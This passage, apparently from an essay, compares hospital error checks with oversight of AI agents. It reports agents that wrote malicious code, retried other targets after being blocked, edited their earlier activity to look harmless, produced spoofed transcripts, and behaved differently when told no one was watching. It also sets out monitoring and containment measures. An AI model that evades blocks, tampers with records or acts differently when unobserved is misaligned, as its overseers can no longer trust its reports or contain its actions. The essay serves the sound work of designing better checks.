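The AISI case is a small piece of evidence on the other side. The agent that wrote the malicious code was a Claude model, and the member of the public who examined it had help from Claude. He already suspected the code and had run it in isolation, so he didn't depend on the model's opinion. The more useful lesson may be that a check can use the same model and still add protection if it is based on something the first model didn't write, such as what the code does when it runs.

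### When the system responds to the check

An agent that is blocked may try again elsewhere, unlike a wrong prescription, which doesn't change when a pharmacist rejects it. The OpenAI agent failed at the health institute and went on to the Medicare portal, and Anthropic's research model looked for other targets when it couldn't reach the intended one. The formula for barriers in series assumes that each error arrives at each barrier once. If a barrier stops 90% of attempts and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A record of the institute's refusal alone would have looked like a success, so a catch should count as an interception only if it also ended the agent's attempts.

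Both hospital charts and AI incident records have gaps, but an agent, unlike a drug, can also alter the evidence. When someone challenged the malicious code in public, the agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In the Hugging Face investigation, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, according to noze. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents, but Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told no outside observer would see its answers.

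Hospital staff also adapt to checks, like the nurses who stuck copies of patients' bar codes to their carts. The remedy was to watch how nurses used the scanner instead of trusting its log. Similarly, AISI plans to limit in advance what an agent can reach and to block out-of-scope actions as they happen, so that containment doesn't depend on the model choosing to stay within its bounds. Logs from the network or the affected organisation would also help classify incidents, because the agent is less able to edit them than its own account of what it did.
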